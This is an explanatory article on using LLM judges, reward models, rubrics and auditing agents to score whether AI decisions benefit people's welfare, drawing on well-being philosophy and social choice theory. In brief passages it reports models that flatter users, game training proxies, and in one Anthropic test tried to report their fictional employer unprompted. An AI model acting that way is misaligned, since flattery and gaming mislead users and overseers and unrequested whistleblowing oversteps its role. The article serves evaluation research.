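# Using automated evaluators to judge whether AI decisions serve human welfare

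## How an automated evaluator judges an AI decision by human welfare

An automated evaluator is an AI system or a formula that scores another AI system's behaviour without a person reading each case. Companies and researchers use such evaluators to check whether a chatbot answered correctly, wrote clearly or followed its instructions. Some now also use them for the harder task of judging whether an AI's actions were good for the welfare of the people affected. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, but a rough definition is enough to explain how the evaluation works.

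The AI decision being judged is often advice, such as a chatbot's reply to someone who describes a debt, a symptom or a quarrel. Other systems allocate limited goods, for instance by ranking applicants for housing, so a place given to one person is unavailable to another. AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks for people, such as booking, buying and cancelling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, part of a project with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, sets out a plan for an AI judge that would detect risks in how such agents behave. Advice, allocation and agents' actions all count as decisions here because the system could have acted differently and its choice affects someone's welfare.

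Nobody can pay a panel of doctors, debt advisers and social workers to read every case. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and described expert annotation as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, generated 48,540 conversations to compare ten AI models. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 4,000 hours to read them all, roughly two years of full-time work, and would have to start again when the next model came out.

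### From a scenario to a score

The benchmark ImpactBench, a set of test cases with a scoring rule, is a working example of the whole procedure.

The first step is to choose a behaviour worth testing and a situation in which it would show. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew 809 "metrics" from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour, desirable in 460 cases and harmful in 349. For each metric, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version. In one example, a learner is torn between a design course and a programming course and wants the chatbot to choose. The test is whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options by their own interests and priorities.

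To get behaviour to judge, ImpactBench has the chatbot talk with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person. Researchers could use records of real conversations instead, but then no two models would face the same situation. The simulated user has a character, a goal and a few planned moves. For example, the learner might stress at the third turn that enrolment closes soon. The simulator words each move to suit the chatbot's last reply, and the conversation runs for six turns.

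The evaluator then needs a standard, which can be a reference answer, a general principle or, as in ImpactBench, a written description of a behaviour. Another language model, the judge, receives the finished transcript and that description and decides whether the behaviour is present. The transcript passes if a desirable behaviour is present or a harmful one is absent.

The last step turns verdicts into a score. With 809 metrics, three scenarios, two age groups and ten models, there are 48,540 verdicts, and the pass rate is the share that are passes. Across the ten models, the desirable behaviour appeared in 68.7% of the relevant conversations, while the models avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%, a difference that a single average would hide. Any average also depends on how much weight each of the 26 source benchmarks gets, so the researchers checked how much their comparisons changed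 under other weightings.

The simulated user has instructions to provoke a failure, so the pass rate measures behaviour under pressure, not how often ordinary users run into the fault. Automation also extends beyond the verdict. A language model drafted the metrics, wrote the scenarios and played the users, while human experts reviewed the metrics and checked samples of the rest. A mistake at any of these steps affects the score, and readers can't tell from the score where the mistake occurred.

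### Kinds of evaluator

The oldest kind of automated evaluator is a fixed formula. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. They need little computation and give the same answer every time, but as Li and colleagues point out, they measure similarity of wording, not medical correctness. For example, "Stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" share most of their words but give opposite instructions. Formulas make more sense for allocations, where the evaluator can combine the predicted effects on each person using a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes. People can then inspect the arithmetic, but the evaluator still needs a source for the predictions.

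A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. *JudgeBench* (2024) contrasts reward models, which score each answer separately, with the many LLM judges that compare two answers side by side. Developers use reward models in training, where the system produces more answers than people could rate. The reward model learns what people prefer at the moment of reading, and they may well prefer the answer that flatters them.

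In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human comparisons used to train an AI assistant with verdicts from a language model. They wrote about ten principles in plain language, showed the model two answers to the same request, and asked which was better according to one of the principles. They then trained a reward model on these verdicts and used it to train the assistant. They used the AI's verdicts only for harmlessness and still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

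An LLM judge is an automated evaluator that people make by giving a language model a transcript and instructions for scoring it. In the simplest version, the judge is asked only which answer is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name and examined it systematically. It tested judges that compared two answers, graded one answer alone, or graded an answer against a reference solution. Comparing pairs becomes harder with more systems because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Single grades can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did a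 lot to make LLM judges accepted, but the study measured which answers people preferred and did not check whether those answers benefited anyone.

A more demanding version gives the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, to check one by one. This lets anyone see which criterion an answer failed and argue about whether that criterion belongs in the rubric.

Unlike these evaluators, which take the test as given, an auditing agent also creates the test. The AI company Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025, arguing that there were now more behaviours worth checking than researchers could test by hand. A researcher writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then plans an approach, makes up documents and tools, talks to the target model, and can roll the conversation back to try a different path. A separate judge model scores the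 transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and people read the most worrying cases. In Anthropic's first trial, which covered 14 models and 111 instructions, some models tried to report their fictional employer for dumping clean water into the ocean. Such a report looks conscientious but protects nobody, so it helps to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

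### A rubric worked through

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to use all their savings to pay off a loan, and the rubric has four criteria. The table gives the weights and three possible answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about emergency savings | +4 | yes | yes | yes |
| States the main risk | +3 | no | no | yes |
| Leaves the choice to the user | +2 | yes | yes | no |
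| Guarantees an outcome | −5 | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | | 6/9 = 0.67 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

The scoring rule is the one that Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, took over from an earlier health benchmark. The judge gives each criterion a yes or a no. The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that received a yes, penalties included, divided by the sum of the positive weights alone:

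score = (sum of weights for every "yes") ÷ (sum of positive weights)

Here the positive weights are 4, 3 and 2, so the divisor is 9. Answer A earns 4 + 2 = 6 points and scores 6/9. Answer B is the same except that it promises the user a result, which carries a penalty of 5, so it scores 1/9. An answer that only made the promise would score −5/9. PRBench allows negative scores for single answers and applies a floor of zero only to the average over all the questions.

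Answer C beats answer A, even though it tells the user what to do, because the rubric gives 3 points for stating the risk and 2 for leaving the choice open. Whoever set those weights ranked being informed above being left to decide, for every user the rubric will ever cover. For PRBench, 182 professionals in finance and law wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, with weights from −10 to +10. They had to give each criterion a label, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before choosing its weight. Other experts who reviewed the criteria endorsed 93.9% of them.

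Giving every criterion the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a case about longer hours in which one answer explained both the benefits and the drawbacks. A less informative answer scored higher because its recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria. The savings rubric would have the same flaw if its writer added "does not give orders" and "invites the user to decide", since both reward what the third criterion already rewards.

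The rubric also omits some important facts, so Answer A gets 0.67 regardless of the interest rates or the user's job security. If the loan costs 25% a year and the savings earn 3%, paying it off may be the user's best option, but it could be ruinous if the user is about to lose their job.

### What people do with the scores

Some scores are used for reporting. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish theirs on a public website, with summaries modelled on food nutrition labels. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since given the tool to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that others would see its results as neutral. An organization such as a hospital or bank can also use scores to choose between two models.

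Developers can also use the same score to train a model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on an LLM judge's rubric scores as a standard method for tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically, such as medical advice. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about, and training pushes the model towards whatever raises it. This can lead to proxy gaming, where the model raises the score without improving what the score stands for.

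LLM judges have quickly become common in research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers and found that fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used LLM judges. In 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. By mid-2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, was calling automated evaluations "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI.

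Product teams have adopted automated evaluators more slowly than researchers have. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 AI agents in live or pilot use and found that 52% used an LLM judge, but 74% relied mainly on human checks. The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on their own intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. The survey data are from 2025, so the balance may have shifted since.

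### From the verdict to a person's life

A score of 0.67 is only indirect evidence about the welfare of the person with the loan. The evaluator's verdict may differ from the opinion an expert would give of the same answer. The expert's opinion may not match the outcome somebody could measure afterwards, and that outcome might not reflect the user's actual welfare. Anyone who cites a score as proof that an AI is good for its users assumes that all four agree.

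An expert may disagree with the automated judge's verdict. The judge might mark "asks about emergency savings" as met because the phrase appears in the answer, even though the chatbot never asked, a mistake a debt adviser would have caught. But the adviser's approval doesn't guarantee that the user benefits, because the user may misread good advice, ignore it or follow it too late, and the adviser may be mistaken about what helps people in debt. Measured outcomes are also imperfect evidence of welfare. A bank balance six months later leaves out the relief of owing nothing, and a life satisfaction questionnaire may catch the user on an unusually bad day. Researchers can't measure welfare directly, so they have to rely on outcomes and an argument about what makes a life go well. ImpactBench compares the judge's verdicts with those of human experts and leaves the connection to users' real outcomes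 to future research.

Two terms from measurement theory help describe how an evaluation fails. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that shows 72 kg every time a 69 kg person steps on it is reliable but is not a valid measure of weight. Once repaired, it is a valid measure of weight but still a poor measure of health, because validity depends on what the measurement is used for. Similarly, an LLM judge could return identical verdicts on every rerun and match a panel of experts, yet still be a poor measure of whether users end up better off.

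Reliability is much easier to test than validity, since it takes only a second run or a second rater. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. They found that the usual check on a judge, how often its verdict exactly matches the reference, overstates the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad because it doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance. Testing validity requires a definition of what the score is meant to measure, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% gave none. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices to support the validity of AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

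## What counts as good for a person

Anyone building an evaluator needs some account of what makes a life go well, because whether paying off a loan was good for someone depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* counts as well-being only what is ultimately good for a person, not what is good merely because it leads to something else. Savings, for example, are good for someone because of what they buy or prevent. What is good for a person also differs from what is morally good, since a gift to charity may be admirable without benefiting the giver.

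Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three groups. Parfit (1984) set them out in their standard form in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

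Three cases show where the families disagree. The first is the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine, which could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were on it. A chatbot does something similar on a small scale when it tells a user that their dull novel is brilliant. The second case is a woman who has adapted to deprivation. Imagine that her husband has always controlled the money, and that she asks a chatbot how to stretch a small allowance and mentions that she is quite content. The third case comes from *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), which describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. Imagine Ted asking a chatbot late at night which shop nearby still sells cigarettes.

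### Hedonism

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued each pleasure by its intensity and duration. If he was right, plugging into the machine is an excellent decision, and the would-be novelist gains from the flattery for as long as the belief lasts. Many people recoil from this conclusion. Nozick thought we want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they care about activities for their own sake than when they chase pleasure directly, so we would have strong intuitions against the machine even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

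The woman on the allowance is a hard case for hedonism because her contentment counts in full. A hedonist can still argue that she would be happier with money of her own, but that prediction might be false. In Ted's case, a hedonist has to count tonight's relief, tomorrow's craving and perhaps an illness in twenty years.

A judge applying hedonism would need to know how these people feel for years afterwards, and how they would have felt if the chatbot had answered differently, but a transcript covers only a few minutes. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, published in The Gradient, says that language models can infer emotions from a user's messages, with caveats. Even so, a cheerful "thanks" from Ted is weak evidence of how he will feel over the next twenty years.

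An evaluator can read someone's mood accurately and still misjudge what is good for them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be pleasantly confused. Parfit uses the case to illustrate a variant of hedonism on which an experience is good for someone to the extent that they want it, however unpleasant it is.

### Desire satisfaction

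Economists turned from pleasure to desire largely for practical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe what people choose. Desire theories also easily explain what is missing on the experience machine. The novelist wanted to write a great novel, and on the machine no novel exists. Parfit applies the same reasoning to deception. If you strongly want people not to deceive you, it is bad for you when they do, even if you never find out. On this view, flattery harms the user in a way that no judge could detect from the user's reaction.

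A theory that bases welfare on desires has to say which desires count. Ted wants a cigarette, and he also wants to stop smoking. If only present desires count, smoking tonight may well be best for him. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If only present desires count, pulling the trigger would be best for him, which is implausible.

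Adding up desires over a whole life doesn't solve the problem, as Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. Someone makes you an addict, and you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, but you have an endless supply, so you can always fulfil the desire. If every fulfilled desire is a gain, the person who addicted you has greatly improved your life. Parfit found this implausible and preferred to count only "global" desires, which are about your life as a whole or a large part of it. You would rather not be an addict, so on this version the addiction doesn't improve your life. Ted is likewise better off quitting, because he would rather not be a smoker.

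Global desires are less help in the case of the woman on the allowance, because her view of her whole life may have adapted too. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar case, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would want if they were fully informed. That may help with the monk's case, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider it only a partial solution. People's preferences can adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment without their making any mistake about the facts, so more information may change nothing. Oddly, the approach also implies that if the woman would want a bank account only after learning more, giving her one today fulfils no desire that she has. Anyone who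 says the account would still benefit her is relying on an objective-list theory.

Users usually begin by saying what they want, so desire theories seem well suited to transcripts, although users mostly state desires of the moment. When Ted asks about shops, he doesn't mention his attempts to quit, so a judge who saw only that exchange would mark a correct address as a success.

### Objective lists

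Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His list of bad things includes deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. On this view, the flattered novelist is worse off for holding a false belief, and the woman on the allowance lacks something important whatever she says about it. The other families of theories can support that judgment about her only with a forecast or a hypothetical. If health is on the list, Ted should quit. So should a smoker who has weighed the risks and loves smoking, though many people find that harder to accept.

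Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit people only when they also want or enjoy them. Parfit ends his discussion with a view of this kind. He suggests that knowledge without enjoyment might have no value for a person, that pleasure in many other things might have none either, and that having both knowledge and enjoyment of it is what makes a life good. A hybrid theory gives more weight to the contented smoker's own attitude. But if money of her own is good for the woman only once she wants it, the theory also gives less reason to object to her situation today.

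A rubric works like a short objective list with weights. The criterion "states the main risk" treats being informed as good for users whether or not they asked for the information. A judge can check some items from the transcript, such as whether the chatbot pressured the user or left out an obvious option, but not whether the user ended up with more knowledge or freedom. Somebody also has to decide what belongs on the list. According to the encyclopedia entry, only reflective judgement can settle that, though the same is true of the case for hedonism or desire theories.

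The three families of theories often agree in practice. Ted is probably better off as a non-smoker according to all three. The Gradient essay finds no consensus on what well-being is, but wide agreement that people's lives go better with supportive relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and positive emotions. An evaluator of everyday advice can often rely on that agreement without choosing a theory. It can't when a chatbot flatters people or helps them tolerate something they perhaps shouldn't.

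### From "the user preferred it" to "it was good for the user"

Most developers treat the answer that people prefer as the better one, without choosing a theory of welfare. To conclude that the preferred answer is also better for people's welfare, developers would have to assume that people know what is good for them, that their choices reveal it, and that they rate answers after they know the effects.

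John Stuart Mill argued that people know their own interests because they know their own circumstances far better than any outsider. This is often reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a guide in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily weigh quality against cost. But sometimes people have no settled preference to report. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* cites a finding from behavioural economics that people lack a stable ranking of their options and construct their preferences when they face a choice. Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. An LLM judge instructed to pick the better answer will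 pick one even in cases like these.

People who do know their interests may still act against them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping the host will move the bowl. The paper's mathematical model applies this to someone scrolling an online feed, and divides the user into two "selves". The impulsive self keeps scrolling whenever the current item appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to continue only when the impulsive self has no interest, and the researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

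Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and *W* the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability *p*. For someone who visits at all:

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the part after that self has had enough, when each further item subtracts *W* and adds no benefit.

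If v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average visit lasts 10 items and is worth 5 to the user. If the platform makes its content more compulsive and p rises to 0.8, the visit lasts 14 items but is worth only 1. The platform could instead have kept p at 0 and reached 14 items with content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q of about 0.93), and the visit would then be worth 7. Visit length alone cannot distinguish these two cases. If the platform keeps raising p because it treats longer visits as success, the average visit can reach at most 15 items, at p = 5/6, where it is worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, the user quits the platform.

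Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that only wants to make its users happy, so the failure in their model doesn't depend on greed. They also don't think compelling content is always bad. In another of their examples, more compelling content is also more valuable, and longer visits mean happier users up to a point. The model describes feeds, but a judge reading a long and lively chatbot conversation has much the same problem.

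Asking people for a rating avoids some of this because it makes them stop and think. But the people whose ratings train chatbots usually aren't judging as users. Developers ask them how well a reply follows the instructions, or how harmless it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A reply that answers Ted's question very well can still be bad for him.

The premise about timing is the weakest, since raters typically compare two replies before anyone has acted on either. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, and a rater would probably like each one. But over several weeks the reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies don't reflect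 that delay. Users can usually tell at once whether a summary or a piece of code is good, so inferring benefit from preference is much safer in those cases.

### What to measure, and when

If a rating at the end of the conversation comes too early, somebody has to measure something later. The table sets out five candidates.

| Measure | What the person reports | Theory it fits best | What it misses |
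|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How they feel right now | Hedonism | Later effects, and false beliefs that feel pleasant |
| Life satisfaction scale | How satisfied they are with their life as a whole | Global desires | Adaptation to bad conditions, and the effect of one conversation |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Objective list | Goods outside the five, such as liberty |
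| Goal progress | Whether they are nearer to a goal they named | Desire satisfaction | Whether the goal was worth having, and what it cost them |
| Later regret | Whether they wish they had chosen differently | Informed desires | How the other choice would have gone |

Mood is the easiest of these measures to collect, but flattery can raise it immediately. Anderson and colleagues point out that mood can also fall when something is good for a person and rise when it is bad. Labour and hard athletic training hurt but can contribute to lasting happiness, while people may enjoy smoking and despise the habit. People also get used to improvements, so a lift in mood may not last.

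Life satisfaction scales and the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire from positive psychology, cover so much of a person's life that they are poor instruments for judging a single reply. A new job or the flu could easily hide the effect of a chat about a loan. Anderson and colleagues recommend them for whole studies, alongside outcomes specific to the decision.

A lack of regret doesn't prove that advice was good, though regret seems the most natural test. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. This doesn't show that he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret were proof, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit would instead compare how glad he would be in each case, which requires evidence about the evening that didn't happen. Researchers can get some of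 that evidence in a trial by giving similar people different advice, but an evaluator can't get it from a single transcript.

In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposed asking users after each interaction with an AI system how they felt, whether they felt more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they were trying to do. A public dashboard would then rank the systems. Drawing on several theories of wellbeing makes it less likely that every question will miss the same problem. Amandango would prefer data covering many years but considers them too hard to get, and so proposed asking immediately instead.

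### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want developers to use delayed measures in training as well as in evaluation. In a position paper published at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that companies offering large language models should provide at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. They cite research in which people readily took AI advice but their well-being did not improve.

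In this mode the user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it has to give reasons based on the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it. Ted could switch to the coach and tell it that he wants to quit, which his question about shops didn't mention.

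The training signals that the paper suggests differ greatly in how much work they require. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty, though researchers would first have to check that these features predict real outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict eventual outcomes from part of a conversation. The option that requires the most work is to follow users over time and favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret.

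The paper answers four opposing views. One is that training on immediate preferences is still the right default, because an assistant that looks after people's long-term interests will seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would leave the default alone and only add an option. That deals with the backlash, but the option helps only those who switch it on, and it is unclear how many would. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. The economist Robert Sugden, replying in 2018, objected that Sunstein had asked about any issue, however small, and had first told people that many others had one. Sugden preferred to look at what people do. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a button that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts each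 week, roughly one in 900.

Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on and that collecting them would invade privacy. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, and propose collecting minimal data from people who consent. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and that nobody audits this. This is a fair criticism of optimising for engagement, but it doesn't show that training on sparse answers from volunteers would produce a better assistant.

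Some would rather redesign the product than change the training. The paper argues that a model trained for approval will keep working against any interface around it. This is plausible, but the paper offers no experimental evidence for it.

The remaining objection is that such a mode would be paternalistic, imposing somebody else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can switch it off. They concede that defaults, labels and framing would still steer people, and want these audited too.

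### The paternalism objection

One way to avoid imposing values on people is to let them judge the result. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise, and said the aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein readily calls this paternalism, but says the standard is meant to limit what the paternalist may aim at. He compares this kind of paternalism to a GPS, which can find a better route than the driver but leaves the destination to the driver.

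The standard works well for Ted, one of Sunstein's characters, who sees graphic warnings on a cigarette packet, quits and is glad. He had wanted to quit all along. It works less well for Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would have liked an expensive plan with better cover just as much if that had been the default. Similarly, Thomas will have a risky operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuse it if the doctor stresses the dangers. Sunstein concedes that such cases require some direct inquiry into welfare. People's own judgement still rules out results they would dislike, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining results is best.

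Sugden thinks the problem is more basic because the later judgement may not be stable. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that frames the risks differently and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on the context, his doctor can't use it to decide which context to create. Sugden also sees no psychological basis for assuming that people have hidden, stable preferences that the doctor could appeal to instead, such as what Thomas would want if he were informed and free of bias.

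A chatbot can be in the doctor's position and also influence the later judgement. A user who rates the chatbot's advice a month later may have discussed it with the chatbot every week in between. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards advice that turned out well, but also conversation that leaves people pleased with the outcome, whatever it was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related worry, that a system optimising for people's current preferences may shift or manipulate those preferences.

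Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, is nevertheless optimistic about Choice Engines, AI systems that would adapt to each person, help them overcome biases and missing information, and leave them free to choose. He recognises that self-interested or badly informed actors could misuse such systems, and wants legal safeguards. Brendan McCord replied in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* with an objection that applies even if the advice is excellent and nobody manipulates anyone. He points out that Mill also valued choosing because it develops the chooser. Our mental and moral powers, Mill wrote, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years may end up with a better car and better insurance but be unable to tell whether the recommendations are good, so that her freedom to opt out is no longer meaningful.

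McCord also asks who defines the unbiased chooser that the system is supposed to serve. In practice, the system determines whether a late-night snack counts as a lapse or a preference. Its recommendations then shape what the person wants, which shapes the next recommendation, until she wants what it recommends. Measured welfare could rise at every step. An evaluator that looked only at outcomes would give the same score to a person with good judgement and to one who relies on an AI system for it.

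There is still little evidence that help from AI makes people less able to run their own lives. McCord cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on exams taken without it. This shows that help can make people learn a skill less well, which is a narrower effect.

Distinguishing a theory of welfare from permission to act on it can answer part of the objection. According to the encyclopedia entry, someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference in their lives. An evaluator can also count autonomy as a good, so that an assistant loses points for taking over a decision. A researcher who reports that a chatbot's advice leaves smokers worse off isn't interfering with anyone. But once a developer trains a model on that researcher's scores, the view of a good life behind those scores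 affects everyone who uses the model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an assistant by the standards of its role, and they think the people affected should agree on those standards. They suggest that a good assistant admits its uncertainty about what a person values, doesn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard, and lets people's values change without manipulating them. These standards are convenient for an evaluator because a transcript contains much more evidence about how an assistant behaved than about how the user's life went. But Ted could still be smoking a year later even if his assistant met all of them.

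## Weighing one person's welfare against another's

Ted's question about cigarettes mainly concerns Ted, but many AI decisions help some people and harm others. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, use the example of an AI system that decides on mortgage applications for a bank. The bank's budget is limited, so a loan to one applicant can mean a refusal for another. Even if an evaluator had an exact number for how well each applicant's life went afterwards, it would still need a rule for telling whether one list of these numbers is better than another.

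Any evaluator that gives a single score to a decision affecting several people uses a social welfare function, a rule for combining their individual welfare, even if nobody wrote it down. Averaging users' ratings counts a point for one user as much as a point for any other, while reporting the share of satisfied users ignores how unhappy the rest are.

### Three rules and one example

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) defines the most common rules for combining people's welfare. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's welfare, the maximin (or egalitarian) rule considers only the welfare of the worst-off person, and the Nash product multiplies everyone's welfare together. Suppose option A gives three people 10, 10 and 1, while option B gives them 6, 6 and 5. Option A has the higher sum (21 against 17), but option B has the higher minimum (5 against 1) and the higher product (180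 against 100).

| Rule | Option A (10, 10, 1) | Option B (6, 6, 5) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 17 | A |
| Maximin | 1 | 5 | B |
| Nash product | 100 | 180 | B |

Adding up welfare scores ignores how welfare is distributed. As Endriss points out, the sum ranks 101 for one person and 0 for another above 50 for each. Maximin, which compares options only by their worst-off person, can ignore large losses to everyone else. Suppose option A gives three people 10, 10 and 1, while option B gives each of them 2. Maximin favours B, although two people lose 8 points each so that the third can gain one. The product of the scores favours A, by 100 to 8. It rewards a higher total, but also a more equal division of the same total.

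These results depend on whether the three people's numbers are on the same scale. Suppose the third person's scale has smaller units, so that all her numbers are ten times larger. A becomes 10, 10, 10 and B becomes 6, 6, 50. The sum now favours B, maximin favours A, and only the product gives the same answer as before. Suppose instead that her scale starts from a different zero, which adds 6 to both her original numbers. A becomes 10, 10, 7 and B becomes 6, 6, 11. The sum still favours A by four points, but maximin and the product both switch to A. So the sum requires a common unit, and the product requires a meaningful zero for each person. Maximin requires only a ranking of who is worse off than whom, not by how much.

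### Arrow's theorem

Often an evaluator has no welfare numbers at all and knows only which options each person prefers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rankings alone are a poor basis for a collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions:

- The rule has to work for any set of individual rankings.
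- The group's ranking has to cover all the options and be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of C.

With three or more options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

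Designers of voting rules usually give up the last condition, which leaves them with many rules that disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, who could also be people ranking three chatbot answers. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Under a third method, ranked pairs, B wins.

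Arrow's theorem applies to rankings because they omit how much each person stands to gain or lose. In the three-person example, two people would still prefer A and one would still prefer B even if the third person stood to gain 400 points from B. An evaluator can avoid the theorem's impossibility result if it has welfare levels that are comparable across people, for example by adding them up. The sum works for any set of numbers, ranks all the options consistently, respects unanimity, compares A with B without regard to C, and has no dictator.

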